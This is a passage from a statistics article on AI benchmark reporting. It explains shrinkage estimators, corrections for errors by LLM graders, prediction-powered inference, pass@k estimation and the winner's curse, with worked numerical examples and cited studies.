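Shrinkage helps the roughly 94% of models in this group that are within the limit. But the other 6% include the models that readers care about most. A model with a true score of 75 would get an estimate of 65.9 on average, and the interval around that estimate would nearly always exclude 75.

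Medical statisticians face the same trade-off when they estimate a drug's effect in small groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials with 25 subgroups each. The plain subgroup estimates had the largest typical error, but they had almost no bias and their intervals had the right coverage. All the shrinkage methods had smaller errors, but stronger shrinkage brought more bias and lower coverage. The most extreme form gave every subgroup the overall result. When the subgroups truly differed, its coverage in the subgroup where it was lowest was between 2% and 39%.

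High scores should still be shrunk. A reader sees a model's observed score of 75 without knowing its true score. If the description of the group is correct, the shrunken estimate is closer to the true score than the raw score is for about 93% of the models that score 75.

More seriously, the new model may not belong to the group at all. AI models improve quickly, so the average of older models is probably too low a target for a new one. If models of the new generation average 68 with the same spread, the best estimate after a score of 75 is 70.7 rather than 65.9. Changing the comparison group therefore moves the estimate by about one standard error of the evaluation.

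### Improving several estimates at once

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator knows the group's mean and spread. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein published a rule that needs neither. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, describe it for k independent, normally distributed measurements, each with a standard error of 1. The analyst picks any initial guesses gᵢ before seeing the measurements xᵢ, and then estimates each true value θᵢ by

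gᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (xᵢ − gᵢ), where S is the sum of (xᵢ − gᵢ)² over all k measurements.

If k is at least three, the expected total squared error is smaller than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The raw total is k. With perfect guesses, the rule brings it down to 2. In general it is at most

k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + the sum of (θᵢ − gᵢ)²).

For ten measurements, perfect guesses reduce the total from 10 to 2. If every guess is wrong by five standard errors, the formula guarantees a reduction only to 9.75, because bad guesses make S large and the rule then hardly moves the measurements.

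The result is known as Stein's paradox because the quantities don't have to be related. An analyst could apply the rule to a coding score, a crop yield and the weight of a parcel, each divided by its standard error, and still expect a smaller total error. The paradox is less troubling because the guarantee covers only the total. The estimate of the crop yield may well get worse, and someone who cares only about crops has no reason to accept that. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) calls the total "compound risk". Minimising it makes sense when one person has to act on all the estimates, for example when choosing among 20 AI models.

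Efron and Morris tested the method on the batting averages of 18 major league players, using each player's first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The method shrank each average about 80% of the way toward the average for all 18 players, which Efron and Morris (1977) give as .265. On a scale that gives all the averages roughly the same variance, this reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. The shrunken average was a closer prediction than the original average for 15 of the 18 players.

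Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. Efron and Morris had included him as an unusually good hitter, to make the test harder. He was batting .400, and the rule predicted .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the raw average was slightly closer. People who followed baseball knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but the rule used only the 45 at-bats. With 18 players, the rule's expected squared error for a single player can be as much as 4.6 times that of his raw average.

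A modification called limited translation caps how far the rule can move any one estimate. One version cut that worst case from 4.6 to 1.5 and kept 80% of the expected reduction in error. It predicted .351 for Clemente. But the cap made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson, who was batting .178 and hit .316 afterwards, because it kept his estimate from rising as far as the full rule would have moved it.

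### Learning the spread from the data

The James–Stein rule works because the scatter of the measurements contains information about the true spread. Empirical Bayes methods use it to estimate that spread directly. If many models' scores have a variance of 41 and noise accounts for 25, the true scores must have a variance of about 16, which gives τ = 4. The evaluator then puts the estimated mean and spread into the shrinkage formula.

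*Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) applies this to estimates of how much each school in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, affects test scores, measured in standard deviations of scores across students. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052 for elementary schools, compared with 0.153 and 0.035 for middle schools. By a rough calculation, an elementary school's own estimate should get a weight of about 0.8 and a middle school's about 0.95, so shrinkage matters more for the elementary schools.

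When some results are noisier than others, shrinkage can also change their order. Efron and Morris studied rates of toxoplasmosis, an infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage reduced that to 3.5% above. The second-highest was 21% above expectation, with a standard error of 4 points, and shrinkage reduced it only to 19%. The city with the highest observed rate ranked twelfth after shrinkage. The same can happen on a leaderboard where one model has attempted 20 tasks and another 500.

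Empirical Bayes is sensitive to errors in the assumed standard error when noise makes up most of the observed scatter. Suppose the scores again have a variance of 41, but the evaluator's standard error is one point too low or too high. With σ = 4, the shrunken estimate for the model that scored 75 is 69.1. With σ = 6, it is 61.8. Such mistakes are easy to make. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than the usual pass/fail formula predicts, especially for AI agents. An evaluator who relied on that formula would underestimate the noise, overestimate the true spread and shrink the scores too little.

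Grouping results doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate in practice either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied James–Stein shrinkage to forecasts on clusters of related questions, moving each forecast toward the cluster's average. Neither this nor variants that allowed for unequal noise or used a different scale meaningfully improved the forecasts. Related questions can have very different answers, and then their average is a poor target.

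A model's other results may provide a better target than the group average. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on benchmarks they shared, and a method based on those factors predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. An evaluator could shrink a new score toward such a prediction, which would treat a model with exceptional results elsewhere more fairly. However, published scores come from different harnesses and sometimes from the models' developers, so any systematic errors in them would carry over to the predictions.

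### Partial pooling in AI evaluations

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework and software package from AISI, applies these methods to AI evaluation. It treats evaluation data as a hierarchy in which questions belong to benchmarks, benchmarks belong to domains such as coding or reasoning, and each AI model has results in several domains. The statistical model assumes that success rates on a domain's benchmarks vary around a common value, and that the domains' values vary around the AI model's overall level. The software estimates all the levels together.

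The estimate for a benchmark with few results therefore relies more on information from related benchmarks, while the estimate for one with thousands of results stays close to its own average. This is called partial pooling, and it lies between analysing every benchmark separately and assigning them all the same success rate. HiBayES is fully Bayesian, so the evaluator also has to state a prior for how much the benchmarks and domains differ.

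Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on four benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. The pooled estimates differed only slightly from the plain averages, as the shrinkage formula predicts, because the standard errors were small (about 3 points or less).

The larger apparent correction in another example comes from a difference in target quantity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall level midway between the two domains, and Luettgau and colleagues say that the plain average overestimates performance. But the plain average weights every question equally, while the HiBayES estimate weights every domain equally, so the two would differ even without noise.

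Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework particularly for small datasets, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, where the prior matters much more. In the examples above, the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 points for a success rate near 50%. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweigh this prior. But a score from 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points. If the true spread were 2.5 points, the formula would give a domain's own score a weight of about 5%. An evaluator who reused this prior with 20 tasks per domain would therefore report close to the overall average for every domain. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, and argue that stating priors openly lets other researchers criticise them.

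There is less direct evidence that pooling makes AI evaluation results more accurate. Luettgau and colleagues tested four AI models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task. They compared three statistical models by how well each was expected to predict new data. The best one had a separate success rate for each task, which fit the data well because agents usually passed or failed every attempt at a task. But all three statistical models used partial pooling, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of pooling.

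A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with simpler methods. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps on an agent benchmark were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a rule that always reported 60% would be perfectly stable. The follow-up also notes that hierarchical models are still rarely used in evaluations.

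*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) examines whether evaluators can end a test early without changing its conclusions. It pools comparisons between full and shortened runs, and uses shrinkage to settle individual comparisons that were undecided. This is reasonable if the comparisons are similar, but the verdict on each then depends partly on the results of the others.

### When there is only one study

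Partial pooling requires several results, and sometimes there is only one. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some programming tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools. A later reanalysis addressed what this result implies about similar trials with other developers and projects.

The reanalysis treats the measured effect as the sum of an average effect across possible trials, a deviation specific to this trial, and ordinary sampling noise. One trial contains no information about how much trials differ, so the spread between trials has to come from a prior. The reanalysis based this prior on two sets of earlier meta-analyses, which combine several studies of the same question. One set had 276 meta-analyses of medical trials and the other had six in economics. The typical spread between trials was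 0.22 on a logarithmic scale in medicine and 0.31 in economics.

The estimate for METR's own trial moved by no more than one or two percentage points under any of the five priors in the reanalysis. The formula predicts such a small change because the trial's standard error was about 0.08 on the same scale, which gives its own result a weight of roughly 0.9.

The conclusion about developers in general changed much more. For the original trial alone, the 95% interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in working time. For the average effect across trials, one of the economics priors gave an interval from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase. The narrowest interval, from one of the medical priors, still ran from a 29% decrease to a 70% increase. Depending on the prior, the probability that AI tools slow developers down on average was between 66% and 79%.

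So the prior mainly added uncertainty here, by changing the target from this trial's effect to the average over trials. An analyst who generalises from one trial without such a prior in effect assumes that trials don't differ, which is hard to defend. But it's debatable whether medicine and economics are good guides to AI tools. According to the reanalysis, the intervals may still be too narrow, because the effects of AI could vary more than those of drugs or economic policies.

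### The case for publishing the raw score

Shrinkage usually makes estimates more accurate, but one reason not to publish shrunken scores in place of raw ones is that readers have different priors. If a model has a raw score of 75 with a standard error of 5, a reader who expects models like this one to average 60, with a spread of 4, would shrink the score to 65.9. Another who expects an average of 68, with a spread of 6, would shrink it to 72.1. If the evaluator publishes only 65.9, neither reader can do the calculation properly. The first may also mistake 65.9 for a raw score and shrink it again, to 62.3.

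Averaging shrunken scores also gives the prior far too much weight, because every evaluator has already included it. Suppose three independent evaluators test the model and their raw scores average 75. The average has a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, so w rises to 0.66 and the best estimate is 69.9. If each evaluator shrinks their score first and a reader then averages the three published numbers, the result is 65.9, the same as for a single evaluation with a score of 75. With ten evaluators and the same raw average, the best estimate would be 73, but the average of the shrunken scores would still be 65.9.

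The underlying problem is that readers can't recover the raw score from the shrunken one unless they know the group mean and the weight the evaluator used (for example, 60 and 0.39).

Hull and Kolesár generally favour shrinkage but advise against it for several purposes. A researcher who wants to know how much schools differ should estimate the spread directly. In the example with AI models, the standard deviation is 4 points for the true scores, 6.4 for the raw scores, which include noise, and only 2.5 for the shrunken scores. Regressions don't need shrinkage either. If a researcher related the shrunken scores to the computing power used in training, the estimated slope would be only 39% of its correct size.

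They also see no need for empirical Bayes when the question is about one teacher, because shrinkage improves estimates on average across a group, and a parent or regulator interested in one case doesn't benefit from better estimates of the others. A Bayesian would reply that information about comparable cases is still relevant to this one. The two sides disagree about what to average over. The raw score is unbiased over repeated tests of the same model, while the shrunken one may be heavily biased. But across many different models that all happen to score 75, the shrunken estimate is right on average and the raw score is 9 points too high.

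### Do fat tails remove the need for shrinkage?

A common objection is that true differences are often much larger than a bell curve implies. If the best item in a group is ten standard deviations above the average, ordinary measurement noise is negligible, and shrinking the item's estimate would be a serious mistake.

To test this, suppose 95% of models come from the familiar group, with a mean of 60 and a spread of 4, but the other 5% come from a group with the same mean and a spread of 20. The standard error is still 5 points.

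| Observed score | Estimate with a bell curve | Estimate with fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| 70 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| 75 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 80 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| 85 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The objection is correct for extreme scores. A score of 85 almost certainly comes from the wider group, so the best estimate is only about 2 points lower. But most scores are near the middle, where fat tails make almost no difference. Even a score of 75 needs a correction of nearly 8 points. With fat tails, shrinkage should therefore be strong in the middle and weak at the extremes. Limited translation approximates this pattern.

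The objection is also weaker for pass rates than for quantities without an upper limit. In the original example, a model ten standard deviations above the mean would have to score 100%. Time horizons and effects on income can vary over several orders of magnitude, so fat tails are more plausible for them.

Whether the noise has fat tails also matters. A leaked test set or a broken grader could add 20 points at once, and the central limit theorem, which defenders of the objection cite, doesn't cover such failures. If they are more common than truly exceptional models, an extreme score should make an evaluator more suspicious. The evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the model is exceptional or the evaluation failed, so they have to inspect the outputs or run fresh tasks.

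### Hours and log hours

An estimate that is unbiased on one scale is usually biased on another. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of raw estimates, that these estimates are neutral because they are unbiased.

Suppose a model can handle tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours, and an evaluation is equally likely to give 4 hours or 16. On a logarithmic scale, the halving and the doubling cancel, so the estimate is unbiased. In hours, the average estimate is 10, which is 2 too high. If errors are normally distributed on the log scale, the average in hours is too high by a factor of exp(s²/2), where s is the standard error in natural logarithms. If s corresponds to one doubling, the factor is 1.27. An analyst could divide by this factor to remove the bias in hours, but the estimate would then be biased low on the log scale.

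The effect is small when the noise is small, as in METR's productivity trial, where the factor is only 1.003. It can be large for noisy time horizons, and someone who insists on an unbiased number has to choose a scale first. Readers may reasonably disagree about the scale, since a forecaster may think in doublings and a manager in hours.

Shrinkage doesn't solve this problem, because converting a Bayesian average from log hours to hours doesn't give the Bayesian average in hours. Medians and the ends of intervals can be converted directly, because the chance that a value is below the truth is the same on both scales. This is a good reason to report a median and an interval for quantities that people discuss on more than one scale.

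### Reporting both numbers

An evaluator can report both the raw score and the shrunken one. A report on the example could give the score as 75% on 100 tasks, with a standard error of 5 points. It could then add a best estimate of 66%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 72%, and state that this estimate assumes comparable models average 60% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Researchers can then combine the raw scores, readers with other priors can substitute their own, and everyone else can use the best estimate.

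*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler version for language models, with Bayesian averages and intervals as the standard way to report results. With a uniform prior, 70 passes in 100 become 71/102, or 69.6%, which hardly differs from the raw score. But 20 passes in 20 become 21/22, or 95.5%, a more believable estimate than 100%. This prior pulls every score slightly toward 50%, so it needs no comparison group, but it uses no information about similar models.

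Some reports can reasonably give the shrunken number first. Hull and Kolesár note that New York City's public school system publishes empirical Bayes estimates to help parents choose schools. Parents compare many schools at once and seldom combine the figures with other studies, so overall accuracy matters more to them than being able to recover the raw data. A buyer choosing among many AI models is in a similar position. A regulator assessing one model that may be exceptional is in a different position, and may also face much greater harm from an underestimate than from an overestimate.

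Reporting both numbers lets a developer advertise the more flattering one, which is the raw score if the model scores above its group and the shrunken estimate if it scores below. An evaluator can limit this by choosing the comparison group and the headline number before seeing the results.

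## Correcting for grader error and repeated attempts

Shrinkage adds some bias to reduce noise. Sometimes the trade-off runs the other way, and a formula can remove a known bias from the raw result but makes it noisier. This happens when the grader makes mistakes, or when the goal is to estimate the chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a language model as the grader. Suppose a safety evaluation collects 500 outputs and the grader flags 40 of them, or 8%, as harmful. The grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, is 0.90, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it leaves unflagged, is 0.95.

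Let p be the true share of harmful outputs and q the share flagged. The flags include harmful outputs that the grader caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, so on average

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%. The raw rate is more than twice as high because harmless outputs are so common that about 24 of the 40 flags are false alarms.

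Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by J also magnifies the noise in the estimate.

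### What the correction costs

The 8% has a standard error of 1.2 points. If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates exactly, the corrected rate has a standard error of 1.2/0.85, or about 1.4 points. Usually the evaluator has to estimate them from a calibration set, which consists of outputs that both humans and the grader have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the resulting variance:

SE² = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J².

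Here n is the number of machine-graded outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the calibration set. If we estimate specificity from 100 harmless outputs, the standard error rises to nearly 2.9 points, and the 95% interval for the harmful share runs from zero to about 9%. Machine-grading more outputs would not help much, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.5 points. Uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters because p² is tiny.

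The formula can also give negative rates, which are impossible. If the grader had flagged only 4% of the outputs, the corrected rate would be −0.01/0.85, or −1.2%. A specificity of 0.95 implies that the grader flags 5% of outputs on average even if none are harmful, so it can flag 4% by chance. For a model that never produces harmful outputs, the corrected rate is negative about half the time. Replacing negative values with zero always brings them closer to the true rate, but it makes the average too high. The harmless model would then get an average rate of about 0.5%, even if the grader's error rates were known. Someone who plans to average many such evaluations should therefore keep the negative values.

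Whether to correct depends on the true rate. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared error) in percentage points for 500 outputs and the same grader. The last column assumes that the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from 100 human-labelled outputs each.

| True harmful share | Raw rate | Corrected, error rates known | Corrected, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
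| 20% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 33% | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

At a true share of one third, false alarms and missed cases cancel, so the raw rate is unbiased and the correction only adds noise. When the error rates are estimated, the raw rate is more accurate than the corrected one for any true share between about 17% and 51%. Machine-grading an unlimited number of outputs would narrow this range only slightly, to between about 19% and 48%, because the errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity would remain. The raw rate loses most of its advantage only if the calibration set grows too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 veterinary epidemiology analysis by Greiner, which found that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one.

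### Using human labels more efficiently

An evaluator who can get human labels for 100 randomly chosen outputs could also estimate the harmful share from those labels alone. If the true share is 3.5%, the standard error is 1.8 points, well below the 2.9 points of the corrected machine rate. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader does better than human labels alone, assuming unlimited machine grading. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the corrected grader does better only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. If both are 0.95, the range is 6% to 94%. Harmful outputs are often rarer than that. Lee and colleagues also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot responses is better. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

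Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the average machine label on a large sample and adds a correction estimated from a small sample that has both human and machine labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls this correction the "rectifier". For an average, it is the mean of the human label minus the machine label on the small sample. Suppose the grader flags 8% of the 500 outputs. On another 100 random outputs, it flags nine and humans find four harmful. The PPI estimate is 8 + (4 − 9) = 3%.

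Plain PPI would be a poor choice here, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the machine labels count:

estimate = human average + λ × (machine average on the large sample − machine average on the labelled sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. In the example, that λ is about 0.33, which gives an estimate of 3.7% with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 500 machine labels reduce the standard error as much as about 39 extra human labels would. If half of the outputs were harmful, the same grader would help much more, and PPI++ would reduce the standard error from 5 points to 3.1.

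In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to support a rule of thumb that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By this rule, the example's grader is borderline when 3.5% of outputs are harmful (a squared correlation of 0.33) and worth using when half are (0.72). In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If its errors were balanced, the squared correlation would be only about 0.13. The study therefore trains a classifier to select comparisons where GPT-5.2 is likely to agree with people.

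When harmful outputs are rare, having humans check everything the grader flags is often better. In the example, this takes only 40 labels and eliminates the false alarms. The evaluator then divides the share of all outputs confirmed as harmful by the grader's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is known, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, the lowest of any method here. But the estimate depends heavily on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure without searching many unflagged outputs for harmful ones.

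### How well the corrections work on model graders

Lee and colleagues tested the corrected-rate formula on the win rates of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeated this 100 times. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so the corrected results could distinguish only models with very different win rates.

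PPI has also done fairly well with few labels. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models with true labels for 5% of the items, and the 95% intervals had coverage of 89% on GPQA, 95% on MMLU Pro and 90% on Omni-MATH. Very small samples are riskier, and Arawjo's software package does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

PPI needs a labelled sample that resembles the large one. If the evaluator in the example deliberately labelled 50 harmful and 50 harmless outputs, plain PPI would overestimate the harmful share by about 7 points. The corrected-rate formula works with such a sample but assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the outputs under test as in calibration.

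Fiedler shows how badly that can fail when an evaluator calibrates a grader on one model's answers and applies the result to another's. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the raw labels and 33 points behind under the formula with shared calibration (interval −49 to −19). J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right, but its estimate of +14.9 was much too high, and its interval (+5.9 to +23.7) excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models.

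A correction can be necessary even when the grader agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo simulated significance tests on raw machine scores and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This happens because a grader that slightly favours one system but is otherwise very consistent makes a spurious difference look certain.

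*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of reporting the grader's uncertainty. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. In the calibration set, the grader correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws these error rates along with the reviewed papers. Redrawing the error rates matters even though the grader classified 65,704 pairs, because the false-alarm rate is estimated from three mistakes in 94 pairs and has a 95% Wilson interval of 1% to 9%.

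### At least one success in k attempts

A programmer may rerun a coding agent until its solution works, and an attacker can keep trying until a model gives in. Both care about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If u is the model's chance of success on one attempt at a task, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − u)^k.

Suppose the model succeeds in c of n attempts. The obvious "plug-in" estimate replaces u with c/n:

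1 − (1 − c/n)^k.

The standard unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, and the unbiased estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 0.50.

The unbiased formula averages over every possible group of five attempts from the ten, and half of these groups contain the success. Each group is a fair sample of five independent attempts, so the average is unbiased. The plug-in formula is equivalent to drawing five attempts with replacement, which can count the same failure several times. Its estimates are too low on average because pass@k is a concave function of u, so an underestimate of u lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

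Removing this bias doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. If u is 0.1, the true pass@5 is 0.41. With ten attempts, the plug-in estimate averages 0.35, but its typical error on a single task is 29 points, compared with 33 for the unbiased estimate. Averaging over a benchmark of 100 such tasks cancels most of the noise but not the bias, so the typical error is 6.7 points for the plug-in estimate and 3.3 for the unbiased one. The unbiased estimate is more accurate for benchmarks of seven or more such tasks.

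The plug-in average still has the smaller standard error on those 100 tasks, 2.9 points against 3.3. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not show it is more accurate, since a standard error does not measure bias. They also give the matching formula, C(c, k)/C(n, k), for pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The plug-in estimate of pass^k, (c/n)^k, is too high on average.

Both metrics have to be computed for each task and then averaged. If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@5 is 50%. Applying the formula to its overall success rate of 50% would give 97%.

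The choice of k can also change the result of a comparison. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on simulated business tasks. The training clearly raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the type of business. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

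### Estimating pass@k from fewer than k attempts

The unbiased formula needs at least k attempts per task, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. The average of any estimate from n attempts is a polynomial in u of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k.

The two models in the first example both pass 70 of 100 tasks, but the one that always passes the same 70 has a pass@2 of 70%, while the one with a 70% chance on every task has a pass@2 of 91%. With one attempt per task, their results look the same, and adding tasks doesn't change that.

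An evaluator can estimate pass@k better by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates across tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) used a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) extend this to a mixture of up to four beta distributions, which they fit to the success counts of all the tasks. They then calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. This is a form of shrinkage, so a task with no successes in five attempts is no longer treated as impossible.

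They tested the method on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks, with 80 recorded attempts per task. The table shows the average absolute error, in percentage points, when they estimated pass@60 from only 5 or 40 of those attempts. They measured the error against the unbiased estimate from all 80.

| Tasks | Plug-in, 5 attempts | Beta mixture, 5 attempts | Plug-in, 40 attempts | Beta mixture, 40 attempts |
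|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four maths contests, 30 tasks each | 12.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Five other maths contests, 30–53 tasks | 8.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| SuperGPQA, 3,600 questions | 17.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

With five attempts, the mixture reduced the error by more than half on the contests and by about nine tenths on SuperGPQA, which has many more questions from which to estimate the distribution. Once the number of attempts reached k, the unbiased formula was the most accurate of the three on every collection. On the first group of contests, its average error was 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for the plug-in and 1.7 for the mixture. The test somewhat favours the unbiased formula, because the reference uses the same formula and includes the same attempts. Still, Tironi and colleagues sensibly recommend using the unbiased formula when there are at least k attempts per task, and the mixture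 otherwise.

Predictions for much larger k are riskier. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to test how well 16 attempts can determine the failure rate at 1,000. They calculated the full range of failure rates consistent with the distribution of success counts, ignoring noise from the limited number of problems. For four pairs of model and benchmark, the highest rate in the range was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A beta forecast gives a single value within such a range because it assumes a particular distribution shape. On one set of school maths problems, after smoothing the observed success rates, they found that the forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. Tironi and colleagues' results support extrapolation only up to 80 attempts, and only on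 reasoning benchmarks.

Grader errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and its mistakes are independent. On a task the model can never solve, the chance of at least one false success is 5% in one attempt but 64% in twenty. An evaluator who reports pass@20 should therefore have a person check the apparent successes before applying either formula.

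## Why the highest score is usually too high

An evaluator who reports only the highest of several models' scores can publish a number that is too high on average, even after correcting every grading error and giving each model an unbiased score. This is called the winner's curse, where a result chosen because it is the highest tends to overstate the true value.

### How choosing creates bias

If 10 models all have a true score of 70% and we measure each with a standard error of 3 points, which requires about 230 tasks, the highest score averages 74.6%, even though each model's score is right on average. Because the models are equally good, the one that ranks first does so only by luck. The top score falls below 70% only if all ten scores do, which happens about once in a thousand evaluations. For the same reason, the lowest score is too low, averaging 65.4%, so the gap between the highest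 and lowest scores is typically about nine points.

The bias grows with the number of models, though more and more slowly. The table assumes independent, normally distributed errors. Its last column shows how often the top model's ordinary 95% interval contains the true score.

| Equally able models | Average excess of the top score | In points, with a standard error of 3 | Coverage of the top model's interval |
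|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 1.7 | 95% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 | 78% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 | 28% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 | 8% |

When models attempt the same tasks, their errors are correlated, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. This shared error doesn't affect which model scores highest, so it doesn't add to the highest score's expected excess. If the errors have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons implies a correlation of about 0.5, which would cut the excess from 4.6 to 3.3 points for 10 models and from 5.6 to 4.0 for 20.

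The excess is also smaller when the models really differ. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the problem for decisions in general. If a decision maker has unbiased estimates of several options and picks the option with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard errors. If each option is one standard error better than the next, the shortfall drops to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard errors, the shortfall is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

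If the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though that estimate is usually too high.

### Where selection enters AI reporting

A developer may choose which of a model's many saved checkpoints to release by comparing their benchmark scores. If the developer then publishes the chosen checkpoint's score from that same comparison, it tends to be too high, because luck probably helped that checkpoint score highest. The same applies to choosing among prompts or harnesses.

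Luck can make up most of an apparent improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model saw four of its failures and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The study compared the best version's measured advantage with its advantage on held-out questions in nine settings, and found that the gap was about the size predicted from the noise. If the true effects and the noise both follow bell curves, the real share of a winner's measured advantage over the average candidate equals the shrinkage weight, τ²/(τ² + σ²), so nearly all of the advantage is luck when the candidates barely differ.

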